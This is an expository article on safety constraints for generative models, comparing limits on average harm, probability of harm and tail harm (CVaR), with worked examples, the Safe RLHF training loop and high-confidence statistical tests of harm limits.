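# Limits on average harm, probability of harm and tail harm as safety constraints for generative models

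## Harm scores, sampled outputs and three ways to limit them

A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, produces new text, images or other content by sampling from a probability distribution learned from data. The same request can therefore produce a harmless output one time and a harmful one another time. The usual quantities to limit are the average harm, the probability that harm exceeds some threshold, and the average harm over the worst small fraction of outputs. A limit on any of these can serve as a safety constraint, a condition the model must meet while its developer trains it to be useful.

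Engineers and bankers faced the same choice long before language models. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007), a tutorial on decisions with uncertain costs, describes the basic step as condensing a random cost into a single number. Any such number discards information, so two models can score the same on one measure and differ tenfold on another.

### From prompt to harm score

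A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A random draw then picks the next token. In the standard rule, which *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) sets out, the token with logit $z_i$ has probability

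$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when above 1 and sharpens it when below 1. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. Researchers call $\pi$ the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

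*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token has a positive probability at any temperature, because an exponential is never zero. At $T=1$, a token whose logit is ten below that of the most probable token is still sampled about once for every 22,000 times the most probable token is. Under plain sampling, almost any text therefore has some probability, including harmful text. Operators can exclude rare tokens by sampling only from the $k$ most probable ones. They can also remove the randomness with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

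That probability is sometimes large enough to matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round their training. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The paper also calculates that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, a service with a million queries a day should expect an average of one harmful output a day.

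A harm score, $C=c(x,y)$, is a number that a learned model or an automated judge gives to a prompt $x$ and its response $y$, with higher values for more harmful responses. In training, the score usually comes from a cost model. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fitted a cost model to crowdworkers' judgements of which of two responses was more harmful and whether each was safe. For evaluation, Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. These scales have little in common, and whether a doubled score means doubled harm depends on how the scorer was built.

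The harm score is a random variable even if the scoring rule is fixed, because the rule's inputs are random. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines $C$ as the score of a prompt drawn from the prompt distribution and a response drawn from the policy. Repeating the draw many times would show the distribution of $C$. Its mean is the long-run average score. A quantile is the score that only a given fraction of outputs exceed, and the tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high quantile, where the rare and bad outputs lie.

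Two imaginary models illustrate the differences. Model A's outputs have a harm score of 10 in 2% of cases, and model B's have a score of 100 in 0.2% of cases. All other outputs score 0. In a million outputs, A produces about 20,000 moderately harmful ones and B about 2,000 severely harmful ones. For both models, the scores add up to about 200,000, an average of 0.2 per output.

### Three sources of chance

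Papers on this subject use "probability" and "probabilistic" for at least three different sources of chance. The first is the prompt, since a developer does not know what users will ask. The second is the response, which the model samples. The third is the evaluation, because it uses a finite sample of data, and a different sample might have given a better or worse result.

Model B's rare failures could all come from one prompt in 500, to which its response always scores 100, or it could produce such a response once in 500 tries on every prompt. The distribution of $C$ over prompts and responses together is the same in both cases, and so is the pooled risk, which is computed from that joint distribution. The per-prompt risk, computed separately for each prompt, differs. In the first case the probability of harm is 100% for a few users and zero for everyone else, while in the second it is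 0.2% for everyone. A filter on prompts could deal with the failures in the first case but would not help in the second.

Real models lie somewhere in between, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 paraphrases of that question, written without any intent to defeat the safety training, the estimate was 28%.

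Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, separates the prompt's share of the variation from the response's. In terms of harm scores, the law of total variance reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid x)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the average score differs from prompt to prompt, and the second measures how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6, so sampling accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Running each prompt several times shrinks only the second term. Six responses per prompt cut the variance of the average by five-ninths, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.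 An evaluator needs more prompts to reduce the variance that remains.

Chance affects measured harm most when harmful outputs are rare. An evaluator who draws 500 independent outputs from Model B has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones and therefore recording an average harm of zero. For Model A, that chance is about 4 in 100,000.

A probability constraint can cover any one of these sources without covering the others. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the fraction of safety examples on which fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, does too much damage. Each example pairs a prompt with a fixed, desired response, and the score is the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to that response. The main experiments allow at most 5% of the examples to show a drop above 0.1, a relative fall of about 10% in the response's probability. The probability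 in this constraint is taken over the examples in a dataset. No responses are sampled, so the constraint only indirectly limits how often the model produces harmful outputs.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, instead use a probability over draws of the data. They train a candidate model, score its responses on held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average harm score. The procedure returns the model if the bound is low enough and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Over repeated draws of data, an unsafe model passes with probability at most $\delta$. "Unsafe" here means that the average harm is too high, so a model that passes with 95% confidence can still produce any number of severe outputs as long as its harmless ones keep the average low enough.

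### Training with a price on harm

Most of the constraints in this literature are additions to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adapting a language model to what people want. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. The result usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Next they collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses, and they fit a reward model, $r(x,y)$, to these choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference in reward counts: a lead of one point means that people prefer the response about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Finally, they train the policy to solve

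$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without restraint tends to get worse. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes movement away from the reference distribution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

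Without further constraints, and if training could search over all possible policies, the solution would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ideal RLHF multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that rises with the response's reward. If one response's reward is a point lower than another's, training divides its odds relative to the other by about 7 when $\beta=0.5$ and by about 148 when $\beta=0.2$. The factor can be very small, but it is never zero when the reward is finite. Ideal RLHF can therefore make a harmful response rarer, but it cannot eliminate one that was possible under the reference policy.

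A safety constraint enters through a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda\ge 0$, which acts as a price on harm. Let $\rho(C)$ stand for whichever feature of the harm score the developer has chosen, and $d$ for its limit. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\big(\rho(C)-d\big)$$

over the policy, and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. While the policy exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm costs more reward; when the policy has room to spare, $\lambda$ falls towards zero. The developer sets the limit and the procedure finds the price. In *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which applies this to models that answer questions about images, two such prices move after every training step. One belongs to a limit on harmful help and the other to a limit on refusals of innocent requests, which keeps the model from meeting the first limit by refusing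 everything.

### The three constraints

An expected-cost constraint limits the average harm score:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d.$$

A chance constraint limits the probability that the score exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>t)\le\varepsilon.$$

A tail-risk constraint limits the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs, the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du\;\le\;d.$$

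In the last formula, the value at risk $\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)$ is the smallest score $z$ with $\mathbb{P}(C>z)\le u$, so at most a fraction $u$ of outputs score above it. The integral averages these values across the tail. The limit $d$ here applies to the average over only the worst outputs, so a sensible $d$ will be higher than for the overall mean.

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile, since $\mathbb{P}(C>t)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le t$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the almost-sure constraint, under which no output with positive probability may exceed the threshold. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this ideal critical safety and concede that finding a model that meets it is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". Plain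 sampling gives every token some probability, so "impossible" is the better description unless the operator also truncates the distribution or filters the outputs.

*Safety as a Budget* uses an expected-cost constraint, not a chance constraint, even though its harm score is a probability. The scorer estimates the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and the constraint limits the average of these estimates. Two responses scored 0.5 therefore count as much as one scored 1. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when every score must be 0 or 1, because the average score is then the frequency of ones.

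CVaR needs some care when many outputs share the same score, as they do in both imaginary models. The worst 1% of Model A's outputs lie entirely within the 2% that score 10, so the tail average is 10. Only 0.2% of Model B's outputs score 100, and the worst 1% has to be filled up with outputs that score 0:

$$\frac{0.002\times 100+0.008\times 0}{0.01}=20.$$

A shortcut such as averaging the scores above the quantile gives the wrong answer here, because Model B's 1% quantile is 0 and its scores above 0 average 100. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) compared several definitions that agree for smooth distributions but differ when many outcomes share the same score, as they do here. They chose the definition that takes exactly the required fraction of outcomes, splitting a block of equal scores where necessary. They call it expected shortfall and show that it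 equals CVaR. Authors define the level differently. Rockafellar's CVaR at level 0.99, for example, is the average over the worst 1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a score above 5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Probability of a score above 50 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Score exceeded by at most 1% of outputs (VaR) | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 10 | 20 |
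| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 4 | 4 |

The two models have the same average harm, so a limit on the average admits both or excludes both. A chance constraint with threshold 5 and $\varepsilon=1\%$ admits B and excludes A. Raising the threshold to 50 and tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% reverses the result, because a score of 10 counts the same as a score of 100 when the threshold is 5 but is not a violation when the threshold is 50. A limit of 15 on the average of the worst 1% admits A and excludes B.

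The CVaR ranking also depends on the tail fraction. At any fraction of 2% or more, the tail includes all the harmful outputs of both models, and each CVaR is 0.2 divided by the fraction, so the models tie again when CVaR averages over the worst 5%. Below 2%, Model A's CVaR stays at 10 while Model B's rises as the fraction shrinks, reaching 100 at 0.2%. A developer who wants CVaR to reflect B's severe outputs has to choose a tail nearly as rare as those outputs, and then estimate an average from the few samples that fall inside it.

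## Limiting average harm

The usual safety constraint in RLHF limits the average harm score. *Safe RLHF* introduced it, although Dai and colleagues started from a stricter goal. Ideally, their model would earn as much reward as possible while every response to every prompt had a harm score of zero or less, which is an almost-sure constraint with a threshold of 0. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead. They intended the limit $d$, which their paper writes with the opposite sign, to control the probability of harmful responses, and set it to 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the expected-cost constraint as the standard constrained objective, and its experiments use the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF*.

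A negative limit makes sense because the sign of a score is meant to show whether a response is safe. The crowdworkers' comparisons set the order of the scores, and their safety labels pushed unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, ranging from hate speech to financial crime. On test data, the sign of the score agreed with the label for 96% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the later two.

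### The case for an average

If harm scores measure damage on a scale where amounts add up, the average is the total damage divided by the number of outputs. A developer who wants to reduce total damage should then limit the average. A limit on the frequency of harmful outputs would ignore how far each one exceeds the threshold, and a limit on the worst 1% would ignore all damage outside that 1%.

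The average is also the easiest of the three quantities to train on. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, and for this it needs the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the average harm. The gradient is itself an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

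For each sampled response, the training program computes the change in parameters that would make the response more probable and multiplies it by the harm score. The mean of these products is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of average harm, even for a small batch. Every response contributes to this estimate, whereas an estimate for the worst 1% of responses would depend on about one response in a hundred. The program can reduce the noise further without adding bias if it subtracts the average score of other responses to the same prompt from each score.

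Limits on expected cost also have the oldest theory. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent takes a series of actions that bring rewards and costs, and its expected total cost must stay below a limit. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) analysed such problems with Lagrange multipliers and linear programming. Linear programming applies because the expected cost is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Text generation fits this framework if each token is an action, the text so far is the state and the harm score is a cost that arrives with the last token.

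### Replacing the limit with a price

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty on harm, weighted by a number $\lambda \ge 0$. For any such weight, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least as high as the best objective value that a policy within the limit can reach. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such maximum and that best value. If the gap is zero, a search over the single number $\lambda$ can replace a constrained search over policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constraints on expected values and a general class of policies.

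*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter argument for RLHF. The expected reward and the expected harm are both linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL penalty makes the objective concave. The duality gap is then zero as long as at least one policy has an average harm strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition. A constraint on every response is likely to fail this condition, as Peng and colleagues point out. It amounts to requiring that the average excess above the threshold be zero, and since an excess cannot be negative, no policy can have an average excess strictly below zero.

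A zero duality gap does not guarantee that training with the right weight on harm will produce the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concerns problems in which no fixed weighting of rewards and penalties yields the best policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and a harm score of 1 and the other with 0 for both, and average harm is limited to 0.2. The best policy gives the first response 20% of the time. Without a KL penalty, however, the first response is always better if the weight on harm is below 1, and the second is always better if the weight is above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, all policies tie.

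The KL penalty removes this difficulty. At a given price, the ideal policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with $r-\lambda C$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy in the example gives each response half the time and $\beta=0.1$, the probability of the harmful response falls smoothly as the penalty on harm rises, reaching 20% when the penalty is about 1.14.

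This formula also gives a reason to use the expected-cost constraint. Although the limit applies to the average, the penalty is largest for the most severe responses. With $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.5$, one extra point of harm divides a response's odds by about 3.3, and ten extra points divide them by about 160,000, if the reward is the same. This protection depends on $\lambda$, however. If the average would be within the limit without a penalty, the ideal $\lambda$ is zero, and even the most severe responses are not penalized.

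Raising the price always lowers the average harm or leaves it unchanged. The rate, as the same paper shows, depends on how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[C]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid x)\big].$$

If all of a model's responses to a prompt are equally harmful, a higher penalty on harm does not change how the model responds to that prompt, because no response is safer than another.

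These results describe a search over all possible policies, while training adjusts the parameters of one network. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is no longer concave in those parameters. According to *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, the gap's size then depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. Large networks can approximate a great many policies, so the gap may well be small. But training may still not find the solution, and Paternain and colleagues caution that their theorem does not ensure that it will.

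### The training loop

*Safe RLHF* searches for the policy and the price together. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. The model samples responses to a batch of training prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each complete response. Each token also carries a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy.
3. The program updates a moving average of the harm scores, $\hat{C}$, which serves as its estimate of $\mathbb{E}[C]$.
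4. The program changes the model's parameters to favour responses with a high value of $(r-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The division keeps the steps from growing with the price. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also restricts how far one update can move the probability of a token.
5. The program adjusts the price according to

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\hat{C}-d).$$

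In the second and third rounds, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If the Lagrange multiplier is 1 and the average score is −1, the model is two points over the limit and the multiplier rises by about 8%. If the average is −6, the multiplier falls by about 11%. Updating the logarithm of the multiplier keeps it positive, but also means that it rises slowly once it is low. At a multiplier of 0.05, the same two-point excess raises it by only 0.4% per update.

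Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed weights on harm between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the weight adjusted during training. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final adjusted weight should do just as well when the KL penalty makes the solution unique. The difference may therefore come from the wide spacing of the fixed weights or from the path that training took.

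Later methods still limit average harm but change how the model is trained to meet the limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid reinforcement learning. For a given weight $\lambda$ on harm, they relabel existing pairs of responses according to $r-\lambda C$ and train the model directly on the new preferences. They then raise or lower $\lambda$ according to the resulting model's average harm.

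Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalise each point of average harm above the limit by a fixed weight. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, exceeding the limit can raise the reward by at most $R_{\max}$, so a weight of $R_{\max}/\eta$ keeps the excess to at most $\eta$. This guarantee holds for the policy that maximises the penalised objective, which training may not reach. In practice, they use a moderate weight and do not calculate $R_{\max}$.

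Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), does not change the model's parameters. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses binary search to find $\lambda$, the weight on harm. Binary search works because average harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases. Once $\lambda$ is set, the system can generate several responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest $r-\lambda C$.

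### Safety compensation

The main objection to all these methods is that safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation and illustrate it with two prompts. The model's response to one is safe and scores −10, and its response to the other is unsafe and scores +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are unsafe.

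The argument from total damage does not justify this. A score of −10 means that a response is clearly harmless, perhaps because it is a firm refusal, not that it did ten units of good. Refusing one user does not help someone harmed by the answer to another. The sum of the scores is a sensible measure of damage only if harmless responses count as zero.

Compensation also occurs in real models. Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the same limit did not make it safer. One of the models that Liu and colleagues trained met a limit of 0 with an average of −0.58, but they report a spread of ±16.70 around it. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, nearly half would be above the limit.

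A stricter limit is one remedy. If every response scores either −10 or +5, a limit of 0 allows up to 67% of them to be unsafe, a limit of −3 allows up to 47% and a limit of −9 allows up to 7%. This works as long as harmless responses keep scoring −10. If training lowers their scores to −20, for instance by making refusals more emphatic, a limit of −9 allows up to 44% of responses to be unsafe. Unless the scores have a lower bound, no value of $d$ can control the probability of harm as Dai and colleagues intended.

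A non-negative score is the better remedy because it provides that floor. If all harmless responses score 0, a limit of 0.05 allows at most 1% of responses to score 5, and Markov's inequality gives a similar bound for any threshold. For example, the classifier of Pandit and colleagues gives scores between 0 and 1. However, capping the scale means that a serious harm and a catastrophic one may both score close to 1.

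Even when no score is negative, harmless responses can still dilute harmful ones in the average. Suppose a model's responses always score 5 on one prompt in 500 and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01, well within the limit of 0.05. The developer could compute a separate average for risky prompts, but would first have to know which prompts are risky.

Another argument for the average is that it closely tracks the share of safe responses in practice. Peng and colleagues report both figures for eight models, and apart from one near-tie, a lower average always goes with a higher safe share. The share rises from 42% for the model with an average of 7.5 to 96% for the model with an average of −13.9. The objection to the average therefore matters most when the limit is loose or the severe outputs are too rare to affect either figure. Pandit and colleagues argue that constraining every response would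 make training brittle, because the single worst violation would drive it.

### Testing the average on held-out data

Lagrangian training aims at the limit without showing that the finished model meets it. HC-RLHF, the 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test for this purpose. It first splits the available prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, it applies a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

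$$\hat{\mu}+K\hat{\sigma}\le d,$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent harm scores. The factor $K$ depends on the confidence error $\delta$, the batch size and the size of the test set. The margin makes the model more likely to pass the later test, and it allows for the false confidence that comes from evaluating many versions of a model on the same data. For $\delta=0.1$, a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10, training therefore aims for an average five points below the limit.

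This constraint is more complicated than a limit on the average alone. Its gradient depends on the current mean and standard deviation, which the program has to approximate with running estimates. It also penalises spread in both directions. With $K=0.5$, if a response's score is already more than two standard deviations below the mean, making the response even safer counts as making it worse.

After training, the model responds to the $n$ prompts in the test set. From the mean $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores, the program computes an upper confidence bound,

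$$U=\bar{C}+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

in which $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large test set. The model passes if $U\le d$. After a "No Solution Found", the developer can fall back on an earlier model or collect more data. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the measured average has to be at least 0.2 below the limit.

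The theorem limits the probability that an unsafe model passes to $\delta$. A model is unsafe if its true average harm is above $d$, and it passes if $U$ is at or below $d$. An unsafe model therefore passes only if $U$ is below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when $U$ is a valid upper bound. The test prompts are not used in training, so their scores are independent observations of the finished model.

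The probability $\delta$ thus refers to the random sampling of the test data and does not limit how often a user will receive a harmful response. A larger test set brings $U$ closer to the true average, and in the limit the test checks whether $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$. A model whose refusals at −10 offset its answers at +5 can therefore pass at any confidence level the developer chooses.

The probability that a model is unsafe given that it has passed can be higher than $\delta$. If every candidate that a developer trains is slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them may pass at $\delta=0.1$, and all of those will be unsafe. If the developer tests ten such candidates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is up to 65%. The theorem also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result, so a procedure that never returned a model would satisfy it.

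Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on a small model with $\delta=0.1$. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But because no candidate was unsafe, the runs didn't show whether the test would reject one, and the result is evidence mainly for the pessimistic training.

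### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is usually a good approximation for large samples. Rare and severe outputs can make it a poor one even with thousands of observations. Model B, whose outputs score 100 in 0.2% of cases and 0 otherwise, has a true average of 0.2 and should fail a test with a limit of 0.199. A sample of 4,000 outputs contains eight harmful ones on average, and the model passes if it contains five or fewer. This happens about 19% of the time, nearly twice the nominal 10%.

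The error grows as the tail becomes heavier. If Model B's failures were ten times rarer and ten times as severe, its average would still be 0.2, but about 45% of samples would contain no harmful output. In those samples the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so $U$ is also zero and the model would pass even with a limit of 0.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume normality. It requires scores between known bounds $a$ and $b$, and it replaces the margin in $U$ with

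$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 4,000 prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is 0.017 for scores between 0 and 1, and 1.7 for scores between 0 and 100. The larger margin is more than eight times Model B's average, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.15 million prompts. A developer could cap the scores to get a smaller margin, but the certificate would then not reflect differences in severity above the cap.

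The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts change over time and that people may reword requests to avoid detection. Suppose that a model's average score is +5 on risky prompts and −1 on all others. Its overall average is well below a limit of 0 if 1% of prompts are risky, but exceeds the limit if more than a sixth are. Someone who wants harmful answers will send mostly risky prompts, so the average score of the answers they receive may be far above the certified average.

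Finally, the certificate depends on what a score of zero means. HC-RLHF leaves out the safety labels of *Safe RLHF* and fits its cost model to comparisons alone. The fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it but could turn a pass into a failure. Safety labels help to fix the zero point, but they may not be enough. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons and only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues construct a case of this size in which the comparisons push a safe response's score above zero. Before relying on a limit of 0, a developer would need to check against human judgements which score separates safe from unsafe responses.

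## Limiting the probability of a harmful output

A chance constraint requires only a line between acceptable and harmful responses. Once a developer has chosen the threshold $t$, the constraint limits the frequency of responses that exceed it to $\varepsilon$, and how far a score is above or below $t$ makes no difference. Stretching the scale would not change which models pass, as long as the threshold moved with it. The scorer could be a person who answers only yes or no. This suits harms that people can recognise but not measure. For example, two reviewers may agree that a response gives real help with a crime but disagree about whether it is twice or ten times as bad as another.

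### The case for limiting frequency

A rule such as "at most one harmful answer in a million" is a chance constraint with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and it is closer to what a regulator or a user usually means by a safe model than a limit on an average score is. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the number of queries gives an upper bound on the expected number of harmful outputs, whereas an average score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how the scorer works.

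Safety compensation cannot occur either, because a safe response counts as zero however far below the threshold it lies.

A limit on average harm only loosely controls how often harmful outputs occur. If scores cannot be negative and their average is at most $\mu$, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\mu/t$ of outputs can exceed $t$. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that any fraction below $\mu/t$ is possible, so a limit on the average alone cannot guarantee a tighter bound. To ensure that at most one output in a million scores above 5, a developer would have to limit the average to 0.000005, which would rule out even a model whose every response scored a trivial 0.001.

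The idea comes from operations research. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed it for planning under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. Their later paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), describes a method that allows violations "up to specified probability limits". *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) also credits András Prékopa, among others, with introducing such problems. It treats a chance constraint as a compromise for cases where satisfying a requirement under every possible outcome would be too costly or impossible.

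### An average of zeros and ones

Let $\mathbf{1}\{C>t\}$ be the indicator of a violation, which equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its average is the frequency of violations:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C>t\}\big].$$

A chance constraint is therefore an expected-cost constraint with the indicator as the harm score. Lagrange multipliers work as before, and with a multiplier $\lambda$ the ideal policy becomes

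$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda\mathbf{1}\{C(x,y)>t\})/\beta}.$$

On every prompt, the penalty divides the odds of a harmful response by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. If the probability of harm without a penalty is 1% on each prompt and $\beta=0.1$, a penalty of about 0.92 reward points reduces it to one in a million. In theory, then, a modest penalty can make harm rare, but it is hard to find the policy and the right penalty from samples that hardly ever contain a violation.

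The choice between limiting an average and limiting a probability matters more when a system takes many actions in a row, as an AI agent does. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) require an agent to remain safe at every step of a task with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If a developer instead limits the average share of unsafe steps to 1%, every run of a 100-step task may contain one unsafe step. Limiting that share to $\varepsilon/100$ guarantees that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs contain an unsafe step, but it can be far too strict. If failed runs are unsafe at all 100 steps, this limit allows only one failed run for every hundred that the probability limit would allow. Chen and colleagues show that the reward lost by using the stricter limit is at most about $\varepsilon$ times the Lagrange multiplier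 of the stricter problem.

### The cost of a yes-or-no measure

The indicator gives an optimiser no direction for improvement, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the indicator jumps and the derivative is undefined. With a threshold of 5, for example, a response whose score falls from 10 to 6 still counts as one violation.

Chance constraints also tend to be non-convex, which means a compromise between two acceptable decisions may be unacceptable. Suppose a dial must be set to 0 or lower on a third of days and to 2 or higher on another third, and any setting works on the remaining days. If the requirement may fail on a third of days, 0 and 2 are both acceptable, but 1 is not, because it fails on two-thirds of days. Prékopa identified a large family of problems that avoid this difficulty, in which the noise has a log-concave distribution such as the normal.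 Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that even then the probability may be hard to compute, and they call the combination of convexity and easy computation a "rare commodity".

One alternative is to draw random scenarios and require the decision to satisfy the constraint in all of them. The number of scenarios needed to guarantee success grows with the number of decision variables. Nemirovski and Shapiro put it at 285,063 for $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 200 variables. A language model has billions of parameters, so it would need far more.

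Their own approach is to replace the indicator with a convex function that never lies below it. The tightest such function is a ramp, which gives the bound

$$\mathbb{P}(C>t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;C-(t-s))\big]$$

for any width $s>0$. The ramp starts at $t-s$, reaches 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it. If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance constraint holds. With the best choice of $s$, this condition is the same as requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le t$.

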